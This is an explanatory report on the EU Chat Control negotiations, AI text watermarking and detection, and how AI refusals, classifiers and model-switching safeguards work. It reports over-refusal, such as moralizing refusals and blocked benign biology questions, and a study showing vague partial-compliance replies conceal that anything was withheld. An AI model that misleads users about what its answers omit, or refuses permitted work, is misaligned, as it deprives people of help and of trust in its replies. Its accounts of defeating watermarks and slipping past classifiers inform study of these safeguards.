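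The proposed regulation has changed a great deal since the Commission's draft, which would have let authorities order a particular service to search its users' messages. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, this included client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected this in its position of November 2023, and the national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, eventually did too.

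In November 2025 the governments agreed on a position that left out compulsory scanning and would make the temporary permission for voluntary scanning permanent. CADE Project's *Council agrees on negotiating position for EU rules* lists other parts of their plan, including orders to remove or block abuse material and a new EU center to process reports.

Meister (2026) reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that, by the summer of 2026, the governments wanted to let companies scan all users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects. A reader who knew only that one side favored "voluntary" scanning and the other "mandatory" scanning could easily misjudge which would affect more people.

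| Text or position | Whose messages | Who decides | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Users of a service that receives an order | Authorities | Included |
| Parliament, 2026 | Specific users, known material only | A judge | Excluded |
| Governments, 2025–26 | All users of a service that chooses to scan | The company | Provisionally excluded by June 2026, but in dispute again |
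| Temporary law, July 2026 | All users of a service that chooses to scan | The company | Excluded |

### Claims that misdescribed the drafts

Opponents sometimes described the earlier drafts as broader than they were. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes an article in which Ken Macon says the drafts explicitly required the scanning of all private messages. Under the Commission's draft, a service would have had to scan messages only if it received an order to do so. The difference might have been small for people who used that service, since the order could still have covered users who were not under suspicion.

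Other claims were accurate at first but went out of date. Someone who feared in 2022 that the law would reach encrypted apps had read the proposal correctly. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. It adds that the nickname "Chat Control" still makes many people think of governments ordering apps to scan those messages.

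The headline of Breyer (2026), *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, could easily be misread by someone in a hurry. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, meant that governments were about to vote on a mandate to negotiate, but "mass scanning mandate" sounds like a duty to scan. The phrase "mass scanning" is loaded but defensible, because the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) contains a recital acknowledging that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users of the services involved.

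Supporters benefited from an equally ambiguous word, "voluntary". Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* (2026) reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz regretted the loss of voluntary chat checks by online platforms after Parliament voted against extending the temporary law in March 2026. The scanning is voluntary for the company. A user who thinks "voluntary" means they can decline is mistaken, and the measure will sound milder to them than it is.

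Some arguments for scanning applied to only part of what governments wanted. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organization, called hash matching, the technology for matching known images, effective and privacy-preserving. But according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026, at least nine countries also wanted companies to search for new images and for grooming, which hash matching cannot detect. The temporary law's recitals mention classifiers and artificial intelligence for analyzing text, but the reliability of hash matching doesn't show that these methods are reliable.

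According to the same cable, Spain argued that civil-society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find the videos, they were presumably public, so they are weak evidence for searching private messages. France presented the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession to Parliament, although the governments' own position had already dropped compulsory scanning of them.

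Error rates caused confusion here too. Bhardwaj and colleagues repeat a finding that automated tools under the temporary law reported content outside their target 86% of the time. This can only sensibly mean 86% of the reports, not 86% of all the messages the tools checked. An opponent can fairly use the figure to describe the burden on police and on people who are wrongly reported, but not to estimate how likely an ordinary message is to be flagged.

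### How the votes moved

The temporary law was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission wanted to extend it by two years. On 11 March, Parliament voted 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, to extend it to August 2027, according to the European Parliament's press release *Child sexual abuse online*. Parliament also wanted to narrow the law's scope. Talks with the governments failed within a week, and a spokesperson quoted by Agence Europe (2026) blamed Parliament's insistence on changing the scope. On 26 March, members rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions.

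Support among members fell by half in 15 days. Their understanding of how scanning works probably did not change in that time. The first vote was for a shorter and narrower law, and by the second the governments had refused to accept one. Members also resisted considerable pressure to keep the law. To Vima reported that it came from Merz, four members of the Commission, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that the head of Europol, the EU police agency, expressed grave concern on the day of the vote about losing material for investigations.

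Companies' permission to scan messages lapsed in April, but the governments revived it in the summer. On 9 July Parliament amended the new text to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats. *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the change could cause a clash with the governments. The governments accepted the change two weeks later, and the law now runs until 3 April 2028. The exclusion addressed a central objection from informed opponents, while companies kept the right to scan other messages.

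Majority support in surveys did not get the broader plan adopted. Germany's government ruled out scanning messages without suspicion in 2025, even though 65% of the answers in the German experiment had approved of searches for child abuse material. Reuter reports that campaigners now accuse the country's interior ministry of backing voluntary scanning.

### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

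Negotiations on the permanent regulation are still open after the sixth round of political talks ended on 29 September without agreement on scanning private chats. Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, credited that outcome to both Parliament's firmness and pressure from civil society. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, defended that firmness on legal grounds, telling Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. Campaigners may have strengthened her position, but her argument doesn't depend on a mistake about the technology.

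A document leaked on 1 December has made it uncertain again whether the rules will protect encryption. Ireland, which chairs the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned this could allow client-side scanning. The proposal would not force any company to use it, but Signal users have more reason to worry about client-side scanning now than they did in November.

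The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considers this far from certain. If they fail, the temporary law will continue to allow voluntary scanning of messages without end-to-end encryption until April 2028.

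## Watermarks, AI labels and the fear of false accusation

A faulty detector of AI-written text could lead to someone being falsely accused of passing off a machine's work as their own. That is a milder accusation than one from a faulty message scanner, which could report an innocent person to the police. OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT's text, surveyed people about detection in April 2023, and then did not release the watermark. In October 2026 it announced a text watermark for users in the European Union, where the law now requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

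### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a way to hide a pattern in these picks. The best-known commercial systems now use another method, but this one is the easiest to follow. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) restates the method.

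Before the model picks each token, the software seeds a random number generator with the last few tokens. It uses the generator to put a fixed share *g* of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. The lists change at every step, so no token is always green. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.

Suppose the bonus is 2, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by *e*², or about 7.4. If the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a 50% chance each and only "grey" is green, the chance of "grey" rises to 88%. If the model gives a red word a 99.9% chance and every alternative is green, the chance of that word falls only to 99.3%. The pattern therefore appears mostly where the model has several likely words to choose from.

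To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many words come from it. The AI model itself isn't needed. If *T* is the number of words and *G* the number of green ones, the detector computes

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)).

The top of the fraction is how many more green words the text has than expected by chance, and the bottom is how much the count typically varies by chance. In a 200-word text with half the vocabulary green, about 100 words would be green by chance. If the detector counts 140, then *z* = 40 / √50, or about 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked passages would score that high.

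The signal is much weaker in short passages. A passage of 20 words with 14 green ones has the same 70% share, but its *z* is only 1.8, and unmarked text would score at least that high about 6% of the time. If a person replaced half of the 200 words with their own, the signal would also weaken, with the expected green count dropping to about 120 and *z* to 2.8.

These probabilities assume that each word's color is an independent coin toss. A song that repeats its chorus breaks that assumption, because a word gets the same color every time it follows the same words. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cautions that the *z*-score gives more false positives in practice than the formula predicts. As with Apple's thirty matches, the lowest probabilities depend on independence.

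Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for its Claude models, instead draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and runs them through a knockout tournament. The key and the preceding words decide each match. A word with a 60% chance fills about 60% of the places in the bracket, and because the key's scores don't depend on meaning, it wins about 60% of the time. A detector with the key can later check whether the words in a text score unusually high.

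Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as random as they would be with dice, but someone who knows where in pi the players started can recognize the game.

### The guessing classifier

In January 2023 OpenAI released its first public detector, a classifier that had learned from examples to guess whether a person or an AI had written a text, based on its style rather than a watermark. In OpenAI's tests it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI shelved it that July. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, gives low accuracy as the reason.

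Someone who had tried the classifier, or heard of a student accused because of similar software, could easily expect a watermark to fail in the same way, since both are used to check whether AI wrote an essay. But a classifier flags writing that resembles an AI's, and plenty of people write that way. Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that a person is much more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to accidentally reproduce a watermark.

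Classifiers and watermarks also differ in whose writing they falsely flag. A classifier may do this to every essay by a student with a plain, regular style. With a well-designed watermark, false alarms should be spread almost at random across writers, because the secret key doesn't depend on anyone's style.

The table is based on 10,000 hypothetical essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. The first watermark catches 99.9% of AI text, according to internal OpenAI documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. Its false-positive rate of 0.1% is an assumption. The last two rows use results that OpenAI published in October 2026 for its new watermark, with a target false-positive rate of 1%.

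| Detector | AI essays it flags | Human essays it flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of 2023 | 260 | 810 | 24% |
| Watermark at 99.9%, with 0.1% false positives | 999 | 9 | 99% |
| OpenAI's 2026 watermark, passages of 200 tokens | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| The same watermark after 25% of the words change | 170 | 90 | 65% |

Three out of four of the classifier's flags would fall on honest students. The 99.9% watermark would wrongly flag nine students. The 99.9% figure is the share of AI text the watermark catches, provided ChatGPT has written enough new text. The table uses an assumed rate for false accusations because that figure doesn't cover them.

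The watermark rows also rest on a favorable assumption, that all 1,000 AI essays came from the company that holds the key. The detector would miss an essay from a rival's model. Editing makes the detector miss more AI essays while the number of false alarms stays the same, so each remaining flag is less likely to be correct.

### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users believed cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a competitor did not.

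The 69% doesn't establish that a misconception kept the watermark from being released. As with the fears about facial age estimation, the belief isn't false in itself, and the reported question didn't cover how often people expected false accusations. It also concerned "cheating detection technology" in general, and the classifier was still online that month, so some users probably had its errors in mind.

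The 30% also doesn't measure confusion, because the reported results don't separate users by motive. Some presumably feared a false accusation. Others must have understood that a watermark would identify text they wanted to present as their own, and a more accurate detector would have given them a stronger reason to leave. People with nothing to hide might also reasonably have avoided detection, since readers tend to trust a person less after learning that they used AI.

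Willison adds an objection that doesn't depend on public misunderstanding. Several companies offer capable models, so a determined cheat can choose one without a watermark. The company that marks its text then loses customers without stopping much cheating. The survey question followed the same logic, asking what users would do if a rival didn't watermark its text.

OpenAI gave its own reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said its text watermarking method was highly accurate, even after limited paraphrasing, but that translation or thorough rewording could easily defeat it. It considered images and sound riskier than text and was giving priority to marking them. It also warned that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text.

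OpenAI also worried that a watermark might stigmatize AI as a writing aid for people who aren't native speakers of English. This concern is easily confused with a problem that Liang and colleagues found in 2023, when detectors that guess whether text is AI-written often mistook essays by non-native speakers for AI text. If a student drafts an essay in Korean and has ChatGPT translate it, a watermark detector would be right that the student used AI, but a teacher might unfairly conclude that the student hadn't done the work.

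OpenAI doesn't list losing users among its public reasons for not releasing the watermark. The surveys make it plausible that this concern mattered, and Willison thinks they explain the decision, but they don't show that a false belief about watermarks prevented the release.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI announced its current plan for text watermarking on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), it still describes the method as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU would get the watermark over the following weeks. Rijo adds that the watermark is off by default for business customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), but they can switch it on anywhere in the world.

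The new method, textGrain, hides a statistical signal in the choice of words. In writing about psychology, the detector found the signal in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing.

Only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the detector. OpenAI cited the risk of missed marks and false positives, so the fear of false accusation now affects who can run the test. For images and audio, however, anyone can check a file on OpenAI's website. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes marking images with signed metadata under the C2PA industry standard and, since May, with an invisible SynthID watermark. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July.

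### The hidden-character rumor

Many people imagine a text watermark as a set of hidden characters. In April 2025 Rumi, a company that makes writing software for schools, reported that two new OpenAI models were putting narrow no-break spaces into longer answers. These look like ordinary spaces but have a different character code, so a text editor can find them. Posts soon described them as a hidden ChatGPT watermark. OpenAI told Rumi that the spaces were a quirk of the models' training.

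The rumor was a reasonable guess, since programmers can hide messages in invisible characters, but looking for odd spaces would have been a poor way to catch cheats. Such spaces also come from word processors and websites, particularly in French, where typographers put them before some punctuation marks. A teacher who treated one as proof could falsely accuse a student who had only pasted in a quotation. Someone who deleted the spaces might also wrongly believe they had removed a statistical watermark, which is in the choice of words.

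The idea returned in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude's text would carry an "imperceptible" watermark and at first didn't explain how. *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, recounts that Anthropic had promised the mark would not change the text's meaning or quality, and that its author could think of no way to do this except with invisible characters. Anthropic published its explanation on 14 August and said there were no hidden characters.

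### The reaction to Claude's watermark

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) calls Claude's watermark the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to marking AI output. It reports that the most prominent complaint was that marking code would unavoidably make the code worse. Anthropic replied that the watermark can't affect the choice of token where only one will work, so in code it mostly affects text such as the comments programmers write for each other.

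The complaint contradicts the documented design, but it had some basis. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites studies in which other watermarks lowered models' performance or made them worse at following instructions. Anthropic's explanation includes an argument about code but no test results to support it.

The evidence is better for ordinary answers. Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from its Gemini chatbot. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down by 0.02%, both within chance variation. Daring Fireball objects that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot preferred bananas to pineapple. That is fair for subtle differences in style, but Anthropic also cites a controlled study in which people compared answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

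The blog then explains Claude's watermark with green and red lists and concludes that it must sometimes favor a worse word. This is a good criticism of the 2023 method, which uses those lists. Claude's watermark uses a tournament in which each word keeps its overall chance of winning, and an unmarked Claude also picks between "grey" and "overcast" at random. A reader who wants the single best word every time is objecting to random sampling, which predates the watermark.

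Other objections in the same post don't depend on how the mark works. The author resents a tool that serves anyone's needs but his own, and he dislikes a test that only Anthropic can run. He also asks why a European rule should affect users everywhere. Anthropic answered that it had no durable way to limit the mark by region, but two months later OpenAI limited its own to the EU by default.

The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) collected more reactions, including one from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who worried about a right to private thoughts "free of a digital trail". Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing about the user, the organization or the chat, so it can't be used to trace a text to a person. Chat providers store conversations, but they did so before watermarking began.

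The investor Bill Gurley said Anthropic would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if it alone could read the mark. Anthropic promised a free detector that anyone could use, but by early December it was still in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and some businesses, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Gurley's objection therefore still applied after several misconceptions had been corrected. At the time of The Next Web's article, Anthropic had also not published a false-positive rate, the number teachers would need most.

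Outsiders can't easily check for a watermark themselves. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by asking models to write a number and then name one of four fruits. In a watermarked model, the digits should affect which fruit it names. Ten versions of the test detected no such effect in a model that Anthropic said was watermarked. A redesigned version detected a strong bias that was absent in two Claude models without watermarks.

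The result was still inconclusive under the audit's own rules, because the watermarked model refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more than others. A separate model with no watermark also showed an equally large tilt. When Anthropic later watermarked the two comparison models, one of them developed the same pattern, so a real watermark is the more likely explanation. A worried student could hardly run such a test on an essay.

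Some false beliefs were about the consequences of watermarking. Within days of the announcement, there was a rumor that Google would drop anything made with Claude from its search results, according to Seer Interactive's *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content*. The marketing agency answered that Google had marked Gemini's own text for two years without using the mark for ranking. Even people close to a product can be unsure of the facts. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone said that text from the Gemini API was unmarked, then had to retract the claim after checking with the team.

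Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) reported that customers were leaving, but that claim is hard to assess without subscription figures. Anthropic kept the watermark and has since extended it to older models.

### A correct flag can still lead to a false accusation

A teacher can misjudge what a student did even when a watermark detector correctly identifies a text as Claude's output. Anthropic states that the mark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". If a person writes a text and Claude translates it, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word.

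Light proofreading is safer than many people feared. If Claude corrects four commas in an essay, nearly all the words are still the student's, so the detector has almost none of Claude's words to count. The Next Web explains this, but its headline says proofread emails get a label. Daring Fireball read the same explanation from Anthropic and concluded that nobody could use Claude for proofreading without risking a flag on the whole text. The risk grows as Claude rewrites more of the text, but nobody outside Anthropic can say where it becomes serious without published error rates.

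A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because the passage may be short, heavily edited or generated by another company's model. A student accused of using AI therefore can't disprove the accusation by showing that the detector found no watermark.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Visible labels can also lead people to conclude that AI made a picture when it was only involved, and Meta's label stated that conclusion outright. In May 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on pictures on Facebook and Instagram, partly by reading metadata that editing software had attached to the files. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Some had used an AI tool only to remove a speck or a small distracting object, and the software had recorded this in the metadata.

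Meta's system had correctly detected that someone used an AI tool, but the label's wording made a false statement about the picture. The photographers who protested mostly understood this, and they feared that viewers would think their work was fabricated. In this case, the safety measure itself was spreading the misconception that the photographers were correcting.

Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures only edited with AI, but kept it visible for fully generated ones. The label survived in a form that is less misleading but easier to overlook. Other companies still have trouble with the old phrase. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 the social network X put a "Made with AI" tag on the White House press secretary's resignation post, and that the tag then disappeared.

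### How readers interpret AI labels

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, randomly attached an "AI-generated" label to news headlines shown to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The headlines were a mix of true and false, and of human-written and AI-generated. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false".

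When a headline was labeled as AI-generated, readers generally assumed that AI had written it with no human supervision. A journalist who used AI to tidy one sentence would therefore have good reason to fear the label. The label reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones, so it was a poor guide to accuracy.

The wording of a label changes what people think it is about. In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* (2023), Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which content various terms should apply to. People associated "AI generated" with how content was made, whether or not it was misleading, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with deception, whether or not AI was involved. A company that uses "AI generated" to warn people about deception is therefore telling them how the content was made instead.

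But labels don't always change minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Most believed the label, but it didn't significantly change how much the argument persuaded them or how accurate they thought it was. This may differ from Altay and Gilardi's result because readers have little besides the source to judge a headline by, while an argument can persuade on its own. None of these experiments involved a teacher deciding whether to punish a student, so they can only suggest how someone might treat a flagged essay.

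### The law that keeps marking alive

Marking now survives largely because European law has removed much of companies' choice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output detectable by machines. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the European Commission (2026) confirmed in guidelines that July. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, under an extension the EU adopted in June, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker.

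About 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. In OpenAI's survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, but in Europe the large rivals now have the same duty. Models that people download and run themselves remain a gap, since nobody can make every user keep the marking software switched on.

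People confuse the law's exceptions. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* notes one for routine spelling and grammar correction, and Information Age mentions another for very short text. A separate part of Article 50 requires whoever publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text on a matter of public interest, to tell the audience that AI was used. An editor who reviews such a text and takes responsibility for it can omit the visible label, but the AI company must still add the hidden mark. CEPA, an American policy institute, merged the two duties when it wrote that companies must mark content on public-interest topics unless a person has reviewed it.

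The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content, though CEPA notes that several states have acted. Google began marking Gemini's text in 2024, before the European requirement applied, so a company can find the practice worthwhile even when the law doesn't require it. OpenAI and Anthropic both give the AI Act as their reason for marking text.

The legal duty came before the technology was mature. In a May 2026 study, the European Commission (2026) judged existing ways of marking text promising but unfinished. Access to detectors is also uneven. Schools can apply to use Anthropic's, but it is not generally available to ordinary users, so a student may face a result they cannot check themselves.

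## Refusals, model switching and hidden safeguards

Users notice a refusal more easily than a watermark, but the reply rarely shows which part of the system stopped the request or why. Users then guess at the reasons, and these guesses contributed to a protest against OpenAI in September 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic released a safeguard that gave users no sign at all that it was acting.

### Three ways to hold back a request

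A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. The model then writes its own refusals, in the same voice as its other answers.

A developer can also add a separate classifier that blocks forbidden topics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin. A harmful request that looks almost innocent still falls inside the margin, and a trick that gets someone just past the classifier usually yields only harmless material. The margin also regularly produces false positives, so a student who complains about a blocked homework question may have encountered the intended design rather than a malfunction.

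Instead of refusing a blocked request, the system can send it to a weaker fallback model. Users in a chat window can't easily tell these mechanisms apart. A flat refusal could come from the model's training or from a classifier. A vague answer could come from a model trained to leave out details, from the fallback model, or from a model that lacks information on the subject. Asking the model may not help, because it may have no information about a filter outside it.

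In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models through a programming interface. In 77% of cases the model wrote a refusal. In another 2%, the researchers received an error code showing that a separate filter had blocked the request. An ordinary user would seldom see such a code.

### What users conclude

A common complaint is that the model is moralizing. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this often describes the wording of refusals fairly. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited the company's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

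Users can still be wrong about the cause. A refusal that condemns a request sounds like the model's own judgment, even when the company set the rule and trained the model to follow it. The study used only requests chosen for being harmful, so it can't show how often models lecture people who make innocent requests.

Other users feel watched. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used AI models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. One man told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he aged. When it replied that it couldn't give medical advice, he began to wonder what the company might do with what he had told the chatbot. A woman asked about ritual uses of a prayer and got a reply saying that the chatbot couldn't break curses. In her words, "the safety model pops up." She may have been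 right that a second model had taken over, but the first model could have written the same reply.

People also suspect that a company has switched them to a cheaper model or quietly made the old one worse. The suspicion is understandable, since fallback models often cost less to run. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had degraded its performance. Someone who has experienced this will probably suspect the same cause the next time they get a weak answer.

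### How the style of a refusal changes people's reactions

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 Americans to rate chatbot replies. Each participant saw eight questions, each with an assigned motive. Half of the motives were innocent and half malicious. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes to compile a coffee-table book, or to find jokes that could offend certain groups.

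The reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. A direct refusal was a plain no, and an explained refusal included a reason. A redirection declined the request but offered something related. Partial compliance was a vague, general reply with no indication that anything had been withheld.

Participants gave 3,840 sets of ratings on seven-point scales. The first row below shows the estimated ratings for a full answer, and the other rows show how much each refusal changed those ratings.

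| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction from 5.5 to about 2.1, while partial compliance lowered it to about 4.1. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend partial compliance, but found that the nine AI models they tested rarely used it.

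Participants rated partial compliance as the most transparent type of refusal, slightly ahead of the type that gave a reason, even though it was the only one that concealed that it was a refusal. They were judging how open a reply seemed, and a reply can seem very open while hiding its limits. A company that relied on such ratings could end up training its models to mislead people about what their replies leave out.

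Satisfaction depended mainly on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations, and hardly at all on the motive. Matching expectations explained 73% of the variation in satisfaction after accounting for the other factors (η² = 0.73). That figure is probably inflated, because participants gave both ratings on the same form and satisfied people tend to rate everything higher.

The questions were also very mild, such as how vaccines work and why a balanced diet is healthy, so nearly any refusal would have looked silly. The results are better evidence of how people react to false positives than of what they would accept when a request is dangerous.

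With long experience, users may come to prefer hard refusals to soft ones. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees, who talked to chatbots often, said soft refusals can feel gentler to newcomers but become "camouflaged" for regular users. She preferred hard ones because she could at least tell that something had triggered the system. But she also described feeling shame at her first hard refusal, and she liked the companion app Replika's message that it is still learning to talk about a topic. That wording blames the software instead of the user, but it is untrue if the real reason is a company rule.

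Refusals matter more when the user is in distress. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human help, but one warned that a bare phone number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right.

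### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to answer a request if it looked safe and refuse if it didn't. This works badly when people can ask the same question for good or bad reasons. A technician planning a fireworks display and someone building a bomb might both ask how much current an igniter needs.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed grading the answer instead, and called the result a safe completion. During training, each answer receives one score for safety and another for helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. Complete instructions for a bomb might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. General advice on safety standards and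 licensed suppliers might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness. Its reward of 0.7 is the highest of the three, so training would favor that kind of answer.

Safe completions resemble partial compliance but are meant to be more open about refusals. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5 to explain why when it had to refuse, whereas Zheng and colleagues' vague replies did not mention refusing. A person who receives general advice may still not know that the model withheld something more specific. Safe completions should reduce the number of people who feel rebuffed, but they may also leave more people unaware that a safeguard affected the answer.

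Other developers have moved in the same direction. In Li and colleagues' test, 39% of refusals included some safer help, and 55% offered to help with something else.

### OpenAI's safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon switch some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers), whichever model the user had selected. A week earlier, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company.

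Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Many valued GPT-4o for its warmth and found the new replies cold. Some said OpenAI had secretly switched models. Others thought the company was saving money, pushing them off an old model it wanted to retire, or treating adults like children.

Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, responded on 27 September that the company was testing a safety routing system that might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. Switching happened message by message and was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

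The charge of secrecy was half right. OpenAI had published the plan more than three weeks earlier, but the chat didn't show when a switch happened, and few people would think to ask which model was answering. Users who said the system reached beyond emergencies also had a point, because "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than the acute distress in the first announcement. The suspicion that OpenAI switched models to save money is harder to judge. Reasoning models generally cost more per answer, which makes that motive less likely, but OpenAI didn't publish the costs of the models involved. An adult could also understand the routing perfectly and still complain of being treated like a child, because the company overrode their choice of model when they sounded upset.

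OpenAI kept the routing. On 3 October it announced an update to help GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, recognize distress better, and began sending sensitive parts of conversations to that model. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the model the protesters had wanted to protect, from ChatGPT. Turley's explanation corrected the belief that the switching was permanent, but it offered nothing to people who wanted to choose the model themselves.

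### Claude Fable 5's visible fallbacks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of approved partners. In its launch post, Anthropic said that classifiers would detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (collecting a model's outputs to train a competing one). If a classifier triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic admitted that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal to release the model sooner.

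It also reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests that Anthropic had good reason to stop, so it isn't an error rate. It is also an average across very different users. Anthropic wrote in August that it had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biology student might have triggered the fallback every day while a novelist never saw it, and each could have thought the other was exaggerating.

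The notice depended on where people used the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a label showed which model had answered, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, says that for other companies' software, the programming interface blocked the request by default and returned a category of reason. Developers could turn on automatic fallback, and the response then recorded the switch. People using another company's app would learn of the switch only if that company told them.

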